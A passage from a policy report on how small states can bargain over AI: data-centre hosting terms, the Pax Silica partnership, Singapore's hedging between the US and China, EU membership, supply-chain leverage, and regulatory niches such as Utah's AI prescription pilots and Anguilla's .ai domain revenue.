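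Two months later Microsoft signed a $6.2 billion, five-year agreement for computing power from Nscale and Aker at Narvik. OpenAI has since pulled back from international Stargate sites outside the UAE, according to Fattah and colleagues. When the companies at a site change, a promise of priority access is useful only if it binds whoever owns or rents the machines, which a press release does not do.

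In 2024 a bitcoin mine closed in Hadsel, a municipality in northern Norway, after years of complaints about noise. The mine had supplied about a fifth of the local grid company's revenue, and the company warned households that their network charges would rise by 2,500 to 3,000 kroner a year, roughly $250. A large customer can lower everyone else's bills while it stays, so its contract should require it to pay several years of network charges if it leaves.

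Data centres used 5 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, mostly around Dublin, where the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones. Under terms the energy regulator set in December 2025, a large new data centre must provide generation or storage to match its full demand and obtain 80 percent of its yearly electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland. This moves much of the cost to the developer, though sites may then rely on gas turbines, and higher costs may send some projects elsewhere. Ireland can accept these risks because it already has the industry, but a country trying to attract its first large data centre has less bargaining power.

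Singapore used a competition to allocate scarce power to data centres. It stopped approving new ones in 2019, then reopened applications in 2022 with a contest that judged proposals on their efficiency and their benefit to the economy. Four winners shared about 80 megawatts. Even a small country can choose among data centre companies in this way if more of them want power than it can supply.

### What a 500-megawatt site would bring the example economy

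In the invented example economy, a 500-megawatt data centre adds 10 percent to the 5-gigawatt peak in electricity demand. It adds more than that to yearly consumption because data centres run day and night, unlike homes and offices. If average demand is 60 percent of the peak, the country consumes about 26 terawatt-hours a year. A site running at 85 percent of capacity would add 3.7 terawatt-hours, or about 14 percent.

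A 10 percent share of the site would be 50 megawatts, enough to run roughly 28,000 to 38,000 accelerators (AI chips with their share of servers, networking and cooling) at 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts each. That is about ten times the 3,000 or so that the government could buy under its own programme. Renting that many for a year at $3 per chip-hour would cost $0.7 billion to $1 billion. No developer will give that away, so a "10 percent share" usually means a right to buy at some price. The government might do better to ask for 5 megawatts free, worth $70 million to $100 million a year, and an option to rent the other 45 at a fixed price when computing power is short. The free part would be worth about as much as the whole programme of machines, adapted models and testing costs.

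The table shows how little of the investment in the site would remain in the country. The minister announcing the site would probably cite the full $18 billion, or 7 percent of GDP. The table assumes that construction costs $10 million per megawatt, the local company books a profit of 5 percent on its costs, and the profit tax rate is 15 percent.

| Item | Headline amount | What stays in the example economy |
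|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $13 billion, repeated every four years or so | Almost nothing, since all are imported |
| Building and electrical plant | $5 billion, once | About $1.5 billion in wages and local contracts, if 30 percent is spent locally |
| Electricity | $300 million a year | Most of it if the power is domestic, much less if it comes from imported gas |
| Staff | 200 jobs | $16 million a year at $80,000 each |
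| Profit tax | On about $190 million of profit | Nearly $30 million a year |

Importing the chips would raise investment and imports by the same amount, so it would add nothing to GDP. After construction, wages and profit tax would bring in about $45 million a year, or 0.02 percent of GDP. Electricity sales look larger, but the country gains only what the data centre pays above what the same power would have earned elsewhere. A country with surplus hydropower it cannot sell elsewhere might gain a lot, while one that has to build gas plants might gain nothing. The strongest economic case for hosting is therefore the reserved computing power, which announcements describe least precisely.

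### Whether hosting buys access to models

Supporters of hosting argue that a developer will be reluctant to offend a country that powers its machines. The UAE provides some evidence for this. The United States eased its chip licensing after the campus deal, and Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has signed further agreements there on energy, investment and public services. A host can also withhold computing capacity. A 500-megawatt site would hold more than half as many chips as the largest American site, and its owner could not replace that capacity in a month.

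The UAE's experience is hard to interpret, however, because the country offered money as well as electricity. Lee reports that regional funds were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, and Fattah and colleagues report that state-backed investors from the region are significant backers of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A country with electricity but no such funds cannot expect the same treatment.

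The June 2026 withdrawal is evidence against the claim, because Gulf states lost access to the two models even though they hosted data centres and their funds held shares in Anthropic. The episode was short and involved a developer that was not the campus's main tenant, so it is a weak test. Still, officials in Washington made the decision, and they do not bear the cost of idle servers in Abu Dhabi.

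Cutting the power is also a poor threat. It would break contracts, frighten other investors and shut down the host's own reserved share of the computing power. The developer could move much of the work to other sites, perhaps slowly, while the host would struggle to find another tenant. Leicht recommends getting only enough computing power to run crucial services at home and looking for leverage in industries that AI needs to affect the physical world, such as manufacturing, robotics or parts of the chip supply chain.

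Hosting is a better way to secure computing power than to secure frontier models. If the host's 5 megawatts are in a separate room, with its own staff and encryption keys, the host can run an open-weight model there whatever happens to the tenant's capacity. The host can also ask the developer to install a copy of a closed model in that room. The November rule removed the special export classification for model weights, so this is legally easier for now, though the Commerce Department could still restrict it by letter. A hosting deal is also a good time to seek the guarantees of access that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. The government could agree to connect the site to the grid only if Washington approves its list of critical operators in advance. Washington might refuse, but it would have to do so before the site opened, when the developer had most reason to argue on the host's behalf.

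### Spotting a bad bargain

Grid charges are often the first sign of a bad bargain. Suppose the example economy needs $1 billion of new lines and back-up plant for the site, which costs $80 million a year to pay off. If the regulator spreads that cost evenly over every unit of electricity sold, the data centre pays about $10 million a year and other customers pay $70 million for equipment they did not need. The developer should pay the whole cost and put down a deposit in case it leaves early. The government should not sign until it can say how much the deal will change household bills.

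Clauses that reserve computing capacity for the host country fail when they are vaguely worded. "Priority access" without a quantity is unenforceable, and a quantity in megawatts lets the owner fill the host's share with old chips. A usable clause sets a level of computing performance that rises as the owner upgrades the site, fixes the price or a formula for it, and specifies who gets priority in a shortage. It also binds any new owner or tenant and carries an automatic penalty, such as a higher electricity price for each month the capacity is not provided. Officials should test the clause by using the capacity every month. If nobody in the country has a use for it, the government should ask for money instead.

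Job figures need the same care, because announcements tend to count construction workers, most of whom leave within two or three years. If a 500-megawatt site had 200 permanent staff, using a tax exemption worth $20 million a year to create those jobs would cost $100,000 a year per job, more than the workers earn.

Some bad bargains become apparent only after the deal is signed. The tenant may delay its chip order while the buildings go up, leaving what the investor Winston Ma, speaking to Fattah and colleagues, called "high-tech real estate with empty servers". A host can guard against this by releasing power in stages, for example 100 megawatts at a time, as each part of the site comes into use. It should also monitor how long chip licences take. If a domestic operator waits six months for permission while an American tenant receives its servers in weeks, the host is supplying electricity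 to a computing industry in which its own companies cannot compete.

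## Choosing partners

A government's deal with one partner over models or chips can limit what another will offer. Under the November 2026 chip rule, for instance, a data centre that serves large Chinese customers risks losing its American suppliers. A small state therefore has to decide how closely to tie itself to one producer state, and whether to negotiate alone or with others.

Chatham House sets out four pathways for countries behind the frontier: specialise, align, share or hedge. Specialising means becoming hard to replace in one part of the AI supply chain, and it mostly helps a country win better terms on the other three paths. Sharing covers both a bloc with common laws, such as the European Union, and a looser coalition of similar states. The table lists the bloc and the coalition separately because they require very different commitments.

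| Choice | What the country gets | Price | Early sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align with one producer state | Better access, at lower cost and sooner | Little room to move if that power's priorities change, and exclusion from its rival's technology and markets | The partner's new restrictions make no exception for it |
| Hedge between two | The ability to switch suppliers | Duplicate testing and integration, and suspicion from both sides | Licences begin to exclude the other side's technology |
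| Shelter in a bloc | Common institutions that negotiate for it | Binding laws and slow decisions, shaped mostly by larger members | Large members make their own deals |
| Join a coalition of peers | Shared machines, joint purchasing and more bargaining power | Regular contributions, and possible pressure from a producer state | Meetings continue but nobody places an order |

Chatham House argues that alignment suits states that face an acute security threat, have little technical capacity or are already close to one power. It calls alignment a bet, because the chosen power must remain able and willing to supply the country for many years. Its example of a country that aligned from a position of strength is the UAE, which brought capital and energy that few small states can match. Hedging suits countries, such as Singapore and Japan, that can pay for the extra coordination, have skilled engineers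 and face no immediate threat to their existence.

### Pax Silica

Countries align with the United States mainly through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, from minerals and chips to data centres. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Singapore. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Other counts differ by one or two, depending on how they treat the EU and Taiwan.

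Singapore was the only founder of Pax Silica with clearly fewer than 10 million people; Israel has about 10 million. Qatar joined early in 2026, according to remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports that the members also included Finland, Norway and Costa Rica by the partnership's summit on 25 June. Ten countries signed the partnership's declaration that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

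The founding text of Pax Silica commits its signatories to little. They said they intended to invest together, keep sensitive technology away from "countries of concern", and build trusted systems, from fibre-optic cables to AI models (Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* quotes the wording). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes the criticism that the partnership is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

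At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favours pro-growth policy over strict regulation. Thirteen days earlier, the Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two best models, and customers in the signatory countries still had no access. When The National asked about this, a State Department representative said American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive".

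A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE, Britain and the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Finland, Norway, Costa Rica and the EU were not among the ten, so a country can now belong to Pax Silica without being in the group that will do the detailed work.

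The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not determine how much Congress had approved or officials had spent. The most concrete offer to a trading country is faster processing for trusted cargo through Panama. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million for that system, but the public funding notice listed a total of $0.

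A non-binding declaration is easy to sign, but Washington can later attach conditions to it. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that called signature "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", as quoted in CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Under the draft, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both the US and Chinese initiatives. Reuters could not determine whether the department would ever send the letter. A small state can protect itself by publishing its own interpretation of such a declaration on the day it signs, including which other memberships it intends to keep.

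Aligning with a partner can also reduce a government's support at home. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). That is roughly 16 square kilometres, or about 2 percent of Singapore, which would find it harder than the Philippines to spare the land.

### Singapore between two powers

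China is Singapore's biggest trading partner and the United States its biggest military partner, the espionage scholar Jürgen Kremb told Tatlow and Feng in *China's 'Singapore Washing' at Heart of Nvidia Scandal*. American warships mostly dock at Sembawang and Chinese ones at Changi. Singapore also makes around 10 percent of the world's chips, which helps explain why it was the only South-East Asian founder of Pax Silica. In *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, Ang (2025) reports that local academics expected Singapore to get a seat in talks on joint ventures, protection against supply shocks and access to the latest AI in return.

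Singapore's government has kept its technology options open in practice. Its SEA-LION language models are built on American, Chinese and Swiss models. Yew (2026) reports in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* that the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run self-driving trials in the city, and that the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. Officials have compared Singapore's AI testing framework with the American government's risk framework, and have done a similar exercise with a Chinese state research academy. This lets companies that sell in both markets avoid repeating some compliance work.

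Ten days in November 2026 tested this position. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on the 15th. On the 19th, the new American chip rule made it one of five countries that need licences for advanced chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met President Xi Jinping on the 20th and Premier Li Qiang on the 21st, and Singapore and China welcomed the launch of talks to upgrade their free trade agreement. On the 23rd, the United States blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, four of its affiliates in the region, and a Singapore-based subsidiary of Alibaba. Singapore agreed to cooperate the next day, according to *US targets chip smuggling to China after Huang's return to scandal-hit Nvidia* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

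China was evidently willing to deepen trade with Singapore just after Singapore had signed a declaration against "economic coercion" and technology leakage. The declaration did not name China, which probably made this easier. Signing did not keep Singapore off the US licence list, though it may have contributed to Washington's later praise for Singapore's cooperation.

Some observers think the balance is failing. In *Le dilemme de Singapour* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian compares the city to Vienna or Helsinki in the Cold War, a neutral place where two rival powers and their companies could meet. He argues that the Nvidia affair could force it to choose a side. Kremb thinks Singapore has become a target in its own right. Wong is more hopeful. *Singapore can 'make a good living' in a multipolar world* (Low, 2026) reports his view that the two powers will not collide, which leaves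 Singapore room to manoeuvre, though he worries about companies abusing its reputation as a trusted hub.

Singapore's defenders can point to its enforcement record. Prosecutors have charged five people in a fraud case over servers that contained banned Nvidia chips. *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026), a commentary in The Straits Times, argues that the government acted wherever the evidence justified it. Unnamed sources told CBS News that Singapore had asked the United States to help investigate Megaspeed's suspected chip sales but received little help (*Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months*). If so, Singapore's good conduct brought little US cooperation until the case became a scandal in Washington.

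Staying out of Pax Silica's inner group might not have changed the outcome much. According to The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026), Malaysia, a much larger country, is determined to remain neutral. Yet it too urged its data-centre operators to cut links with seven companies after the blacklisting. Both governments complied because they depend on American chips.

Hedging also restricts what a government can say. Singapore has disclosed a long campaign against its telecommunications companies by a hacking group that security researchers link to China. It named the group but no state. Kremb's explanation is that the government considered the consequences of naming one too serious. A country that doesn't name the state behind an attack is less able to warn others and rally support afterwards.

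### Where hedging still works

In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that governments can fence off hardware supply chains but that software spreads too easily for a clean break. Singapore's experience fits her argument. The November rule restricts who may use its American chips, but a Singaporean hospital can still run Alibaba's open-weight model on them. Wong similarly accepts that some separation may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas.

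Washington has a reason not to push further. García Herrero (2026), in *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI*, warns that if the United States forces countries to pick sides, more of them may switch to China's cheaper and more open models. That risk gives Washington less reason to spare a single small country than a large group, because one small country's defection would cost American companies very little. The change to watch for is a chip licence or cloud contract that forbids the buyer to run Chinese models. Such a clause would end hedging in software too, and would leave any country that relies on a Chinese open-weight model as its emergency fallback without one.

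### Shelter in the European Union

EU members leave part of this choice to the bloc. The European Commission signed Pax Silica on behalf of the EU on 25 June, which covered Ireland and Estonia as well as Finland (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). France had opposed joining at first. A small member may therefore have to wait for a partnership it wants, or be included in one it would not have chosen.

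Member states have handed trade policy to the EU, and most decisions on it need the support of 55 percent of members representing 65 percent of the population. Finland and Ireland each have about 1.2 percent of that population and Estonia 0.3 percent. Each still counts as one of the 27 members toward the 55 percent, so small states have the most influence when they vote together.

Lithuania's dispute with China shows how EU membership protects a small country under pressure. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", and Chinese customs stopped clearing most Lithuanian goods. The EU took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in January 2022, then suspended the case two years later without a ruling. It also passed a law, in force since December 2023, that lets the whole bloc retaliate when a foreign government coerces one member. Lithuania, with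 under three million people, could have done none of this alone, but the help came too late for exporters who had already lost their customers.

The EU gives its members access to public AI supercomputers and to digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore. Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026), in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*, also find large gaps in this shelter. Foreign investors finance most of Europe's new AI data centres, and control over each one depends on terms the member state negotiates itself. Computing capacity and funding are concentrated in a few western members. The United States has also dealt with members separately. Its January 2025 chip rule, since abandoned, gave Finland and Ireland nearly unrestricted access to chips but capped Estonia's, and the June 2026 withdrawal hit all three despite their EU membership.

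EU members' interests can also clash. If the EU retaliated against American technology companies to defend one member, Ireland would have to apply the measures, even though two technology groups pay almost 40 percent of its corporation tax. Singapore can consider only its own interests in such a dispute. Still, the EU is the largest market for Estonia and Finland and a source of security as well as rules, so the realistic question for them is what to add to membership. Finland, for example, has signed Pax Silica in its own right.

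### Becoming hard to replace

A country can integrate with a great power without submitting to it. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (Leicht, 2025) argues that the right policy depends on how the great powers treat AI. If they treat it as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, other countries must pick a patron. To be admitted, a country has to hold a position in the patron's supply chain that would be very damaging to cut off, and show that it can guard model weights and enforce export controls. If the great powers treat AI as a product to sell, a country only needs enough income to buy it and can balance between the powers.

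The hardest case for Leicht is one in which the United States restricts its best systems while China spreads cheaper ones. Events since then look most like this. A country that settles for Chinese models saves money until it needs a capability that only the restricted American systems have. Computer security may already be one, since the best open-weight model did much worse than the leading American models on long simulated attacks in July 2026. Leicht's argument for leaning towards the United States is therefore strongest for defence and critical infrastructure, and weaker for ordinary office work.

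A rough way to measure a supply-chain position is

leverage ≈ partner's output delayed per month × months needed to find another supplier.

Suppose the example economy sells American banks $500 million of software services a year, which the banks could replace within a month. Losing those services would delay about $42 million of work. The economy also sells $60 million a year of an optical part for data centres, which would take 12 months to replace. Without the part, $200 million of equipment a month would sit unfinished. The total would be $2.4 billion, more than fifty times the amount for software, even though the optical export is about one eighth the size.

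Leicht was writing about middle powers, roughly the G20 countries apart from the United States and China, and few small states have such a part. Those that do may not control it. Foreign companies own most of Singapore's chip factories, and a Chinese group has owned Okmetic, a Finnish maker of silicon wafers, since 2016. Chatham House makes the same point about Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and recommends that governments take the power to block such sales. A foreign-owned plant still gives the host country some protection because moving it is slow, but the owner decides who gets the product.

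Leverage also shrinks when a country uses it. After Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers. Leverage does not exempt a country from a more powerful partner's rules, either. The only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines is Dutch, but American export law covers some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

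Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns more broadly that one-sided dependence can leave a country formally sovereign while others control the systems it runs on. Supporters of aligning with a patron can argue that a small state is already dependent, and that refusing to integrate only makes it a less valued customer. This is convincing when the patron would lose something valuable by leaving. Otherwise, integration deepens the dependence without adding protection, so the country should keep its commitments short and its systems portable.

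### Coalitions of peers

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool their efforts in AI for factories, hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. American companies are less dominant in these areas than in general-purpose models. China is already strong in robotics, so the coalition would concentrate on critical systems, where buyers care more about who operates the equipment, and under which country's law, than about price.

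Public purchasing would supply most of the push. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Reserving half a percent of that for the coalition's products would create €10 billion of demand every year. The EU's latest tender for AI gigafactories offers up to that much public money in total. If the example economy's public purchases were the same share of GDP as the EU's, 13.6 percent, half a percent of them would be $170 million a year, most of which it already planned to spend.

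Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and a supermajority would approve large allocations so that no single country could block them. Brookings compares two European precedents. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, its own balance sheet and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American providers.

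Brookings estimates that the effort needs several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible public sources could provide only tens of billions. The Japanese project it would build on, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so its computing would remain subject to American law. Washington might also respond by adding conditions to chip licences or applying pressure through security ties. Brookings argues that Japan, South Korea and Europe supply memory chips, optics and machinery that American companies need, which gives both sides a reason for restraint. A small state is less protected, since it could be the easiest member to punish. It also gains less from a rule that links access to contributions, and a supermajority can outvote it.

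Smaller groups may suit a small open economy better. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School, Liu (2026) argues for coalitions whose members have complementary strengths, so that each needs the others and none can dominate. Liu's example is the optical technology in advanced AI chips, for which Soitec of France, Tower Semiconductor of Israel, Lumentum of the United States and Sivers Semiconductors of Sweden together supply the substrates, wafers and lasers.

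The example shows that such interdependence is possible, but four companies, one of them American, built it commercially. Liu also cites ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, as a potentially balanced coalition, though its members have responded differently to Pax Silica. Chatham House finds that pooling works best among states that face the same threats, trust each other and can enforce the terms, and suggests a Nordic group for data centres. A small state could start within such a group by signing a contract to share computing time in an emergency. This would commit little money and give Washington less reason to object than a rival AI programme would.

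### Comparing partners before signing

A foreign ministry can compare possible partners using a list that it updates every year. It first records what the country supplies that each partner would struggle to replace, how many months replacement would take, and who owns the supplier. It then lists what each partner could withdraw, how quickly, and what would still work the next day. Finally, it estimates how hard it would be to leave each partnership. A country can abandon a non-binding declaration without legal penalty, but leaving the EU can involve two years of negotiation, and Britain took more than three and a half years from its vote to leave. Commercial ties can be just as hard to undo, because staff learn one company's tools and data accumulates in its formats.

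The next table applies this to the example economy, assuming it is outside the EU. The economy exports $50 billion of AI-exposed services, including $15 billion to the United States, $20 billion to the EU and $5 billion to China. These shares are invented. The losses in the table count only domestic value added, at 60 percent of sales, and are upper limits because some exporters would find other buyers.

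| Partner | What is hard to replace | What the partner could withdraw | Largest yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The optical part, for about 12 months | Frontier models, chips and service contracts | $9 billion of exports, plus $2 billion to $20 billion from losing models |
| EU | Very little | Market access | $12 billion |
| China | Very little | Service contracts and new open-weight models | $3 billion, plus a fallback that slowly goes out of date |

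The lower figure for losing models applies if the country has a fallback that preserves 90 percent of the models' value, and the higher figure applies if it has no fallback.

Suppose aligning fully with the United States would cost the country a third of its sales to China, or $1 billion a year in value added. On these figures, hedging without a fallback is cheaper unless it raises the chance of a year without American models by more than 5 percentage points (1 ÷ 20). With the fallback, the threshold is 50 points (1 ÷ 2). Including chips and any loss of American contracts would lower both thresholds, particularly for a country that hosts large data centres.

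The ministry should run the calculation again whenever a partner proposes new terms. If an agreement with the United States would forbid Chinese models, for example, the country could lose its fallback, and the $2 billion in the table would rise back towards $20 billion. The ministry should then ask for guaranteed access to American models in the same agreement, or decline the clause.

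## Using law and regulation to find a niche

Few small states make a component that is essential to foreign data centres, but every state makes its own laws, and some small jurisdictions have used theirs to attract business that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A regulatory niche costs little to set up compared with a data centre, but competitors can usually copy it just as cheaply.

### Why being small can help

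The basic argument comes from research on tax. *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries of different sizes that compete over tax rates. In such models the smaller country usually sets the lower rate, because it loses little revenue at home and can attract a large foreign tax base.

Suppose a small state taxes 10 units of some activity and its neighbour taxes 100, both at 20 percent, so they collect 2 and 20. The small state halves its rate and draws 15 units across the border. It now collects 2.5 on 25 units, a gain of 0.5, while the neighbour collects 17 on its remaining 85 units, a loss of 3. The neighbour could match the cut and win the 15 units back, but it would then collect only 10, so it does better to accept the loss.

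Kanbur and Keen find that a small country loses if it and its larger neighbour agree on a single tax rate anywhere between the rates they would choose separately. But both gain from a minimum rate in that range. The minimum forces the small country to raise its rate, and the neighbour, which then loses less business, can also raise its own.

Governments now have a minimum of this kind for company profits. Under rules that more than 130 countries agreed in 2021, multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent in each country where they operate. If a host taxes $100 million of profit at 5 percent, other governments can collect up to $10 million more from the group. The host's low rate then gives revenue to other governments and saves the company little. Since January 2026 American-owned groups have been exempt from the rules that let foreign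 governments collect the difference, which weakens the minimum for most of the companies that lead in AI. American-owned groups still pay any top-up tax the host charges. Governments now gain less from low rates, so they have more reason to compete through subsidies and rules.

The tax argument applies only partly to rules. A large country that relaxes a medical or financial rule exposes far more people to a mistake, so it has reason to let another country go first. A small government can also get the relevant ministry, regulator and companies into one room. But a neighbour that copies a successful law doesn't lose revenue from its existing tax base, whereas one that copies a tax cut does.

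### Permission to try something new

Utah has about 3.5 million people, fewer than Ireland. As an American state it can't change federal medicines law, but it can suspend some of its own rules for a single company. In January 2026 it did this for Doctronic, whose AI agent renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026), physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and the state does not enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

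Utah added three more health pilots in October, covering prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month and can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

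The contract is a useful model for other governments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement* (2026) with Nolla lasts 12 months from the service's launch and waives only the rules it lists. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, and injured users can still sue under every law the state has not waived. It also may not sell patients' data or imply that the state endorses the product. Because Utah relaxed its licensing rules but kept the threat of lawsuits, the company has a financial reason to be careful even when regulators aren't checking.

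Early results are encouraging. In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This means the AI recommended renewals that physicians objected to in six or seven of every 100 requests. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review and brought outside evaluators into the programme, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

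The state's speed also drew a complaint from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which said in an April letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. A small government can move quickly by consulting fewer people, but it may leave out those who know the risks.

A permit covering five million people is worth little to most AI companies unless it helps them enter larger markets. A small state should therefore design a pilot to produce evidence that a foreign regulator would accept. It should use independent evaluators, include a comparison group of patients who see a doctor, and publish all the errors.

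### Testing and assurance

Singapore has concentrated on helping companies show that their AI works as they describe. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit. A year later it made the code public and set up a foundation whose leading members include Google, IBM and Microsoft. A company runs the toolkit on its own systems, answers questions about how it manages the AI, and receives a report it can show customers. The report does not give a pass or fail grade, and no regulator has to approve it.

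In 2025 the foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The testers found that standard benchmarks were a poor guide to how a particular application would perform. Testers often had to write their own test cases and examine the steps inside a system as well as its final answer. A small country could export this skilled work, and Singapore's planned accreditation scheme for testers would make it easier to sell.

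*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that there is still plenty of room for such a business. It covers 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions it maps are binding, and it concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer.

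South Korea complicates that conclusion, because Schwab and colleagues elsewhere list Article 30 of its AI law as a binding provision that reaches developers. The discrepancy probably arises because the article requires companies to try to obtain certification for high-impact AI, which is weaker than a duty to pass a test. The sample also includes only two countries clearly below 10 million people, Singapore and Switzerland, and Switzerland has no provision on evaluating general-purpose models.

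A small state could fill part of this gap, though probably not by ordering developers to submit their models, because a developer could withhold a model from a market of five million people. Schwab and colleagues also cite an argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for each country, in which case a local rule would do little to make the model safer.

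Offering AI developers a useful certificate is more promising than imposing requirements on them. Of the 136 evaluation provisions in the study, 90 allow or require self-assessment and 30 allow an independent tester. Most name a type of test without stating a threshold or what would count as failure. A state could publish pass marks for a few uses, such as summarising patient records, accredit independent testers, and give a pass some practical value. For example, public hospitals might buy only systems that have passed, or the bank supervisor might accept the certificate in place of part of its own review. Regulators already have power over hospitals and banks, and those institutions can't leave the country as easily as a developer can withdraw a model.

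In Dubai's international financial centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, the data protection commissioner uses existing powers to accredit the bodies that certify AI systems. Schwab and colleagues consider this the most explicit third-party certification system in their sample. A state that copies the approach would not need to create a new agency.

### Legal status and liability

A state can also change how its copyright law treats AI. Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, including commercial model training, and contracts cannot override this right. A company that adapts a model in Singapore therefore faces less legal risk there. It can still be sued in other countries over copying or sales that take place in them, so a global developer has little reason to move its training to Singapore for this right alone.

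Liability rules may matter more to companies that sell AI services, because insurers charge extra when they cannot predict what a court will award. Suppose an AI medical service seriously harms one patient in every 50,000 consultations and the average award is $1 million. The expected cost is $20 per consultation, but an insurer unsure of the law might charge $40. A clear statute that brought the price down towards $20 would attract companies without reducing patients' compensation. Capping awards at $250,000 would also attract companies by cutting the expected cost to $5, but it would be a hidden subsidy, because injured patients or the health service would bear the other $15.

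### Selling a national asset

Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 16,000 people, earns income from AI because it controls internet addresses ending in .ai, the country code an international standard gave it decades ago. The government earned 230 million East Caribbean dollars (EC$), or US$85.3 million, from the addresses in 2025 and EC$196.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anguilla Focus' *.ai revenue on course to surpass 2025* (2026). An American company, Identity Digital, runs the registry for a percentage of the sales. The technology minister had expected the addresses to supply nearly half of all government revenue in 2025, according to Anguilla Focus' *Anguilla’s .ai domain hits one million registrations amid global AI boom*.

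But monthly income has fallen since the spring, from a peak of EC$39.3 million in March to EC$29.8 million in June. Raw Story's *New numbers from tiny Caribbean island* (2026) reports that the premier put the total through August at EC$244 million, or 91 percent of the full-year forecast. If the government compiled both totals in the same way, July and August averaged about EC$24 million, roughly 40 percent below March but still above the 2025 monthly average of EC$19 million.

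Then, on 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and buyers rushed to Slovenia's .si addresses, a rival to .ai. Slovenia registered 46,066 new names in the month to 5 October, compared with fewer than 2,000 in August (Constantin, 2026, *Trump’s AI rename sends Slovenia’s .si domains to 20,000 in a day*). At the registrar Dynadot, new .si names outnumbered new .ai names by about ten to one in the third quarter, after .ai had led by three to one at the start of the year (CircleID, *.si Registrations Overtake .ai as AI-Related Domain Demand Shifts*).

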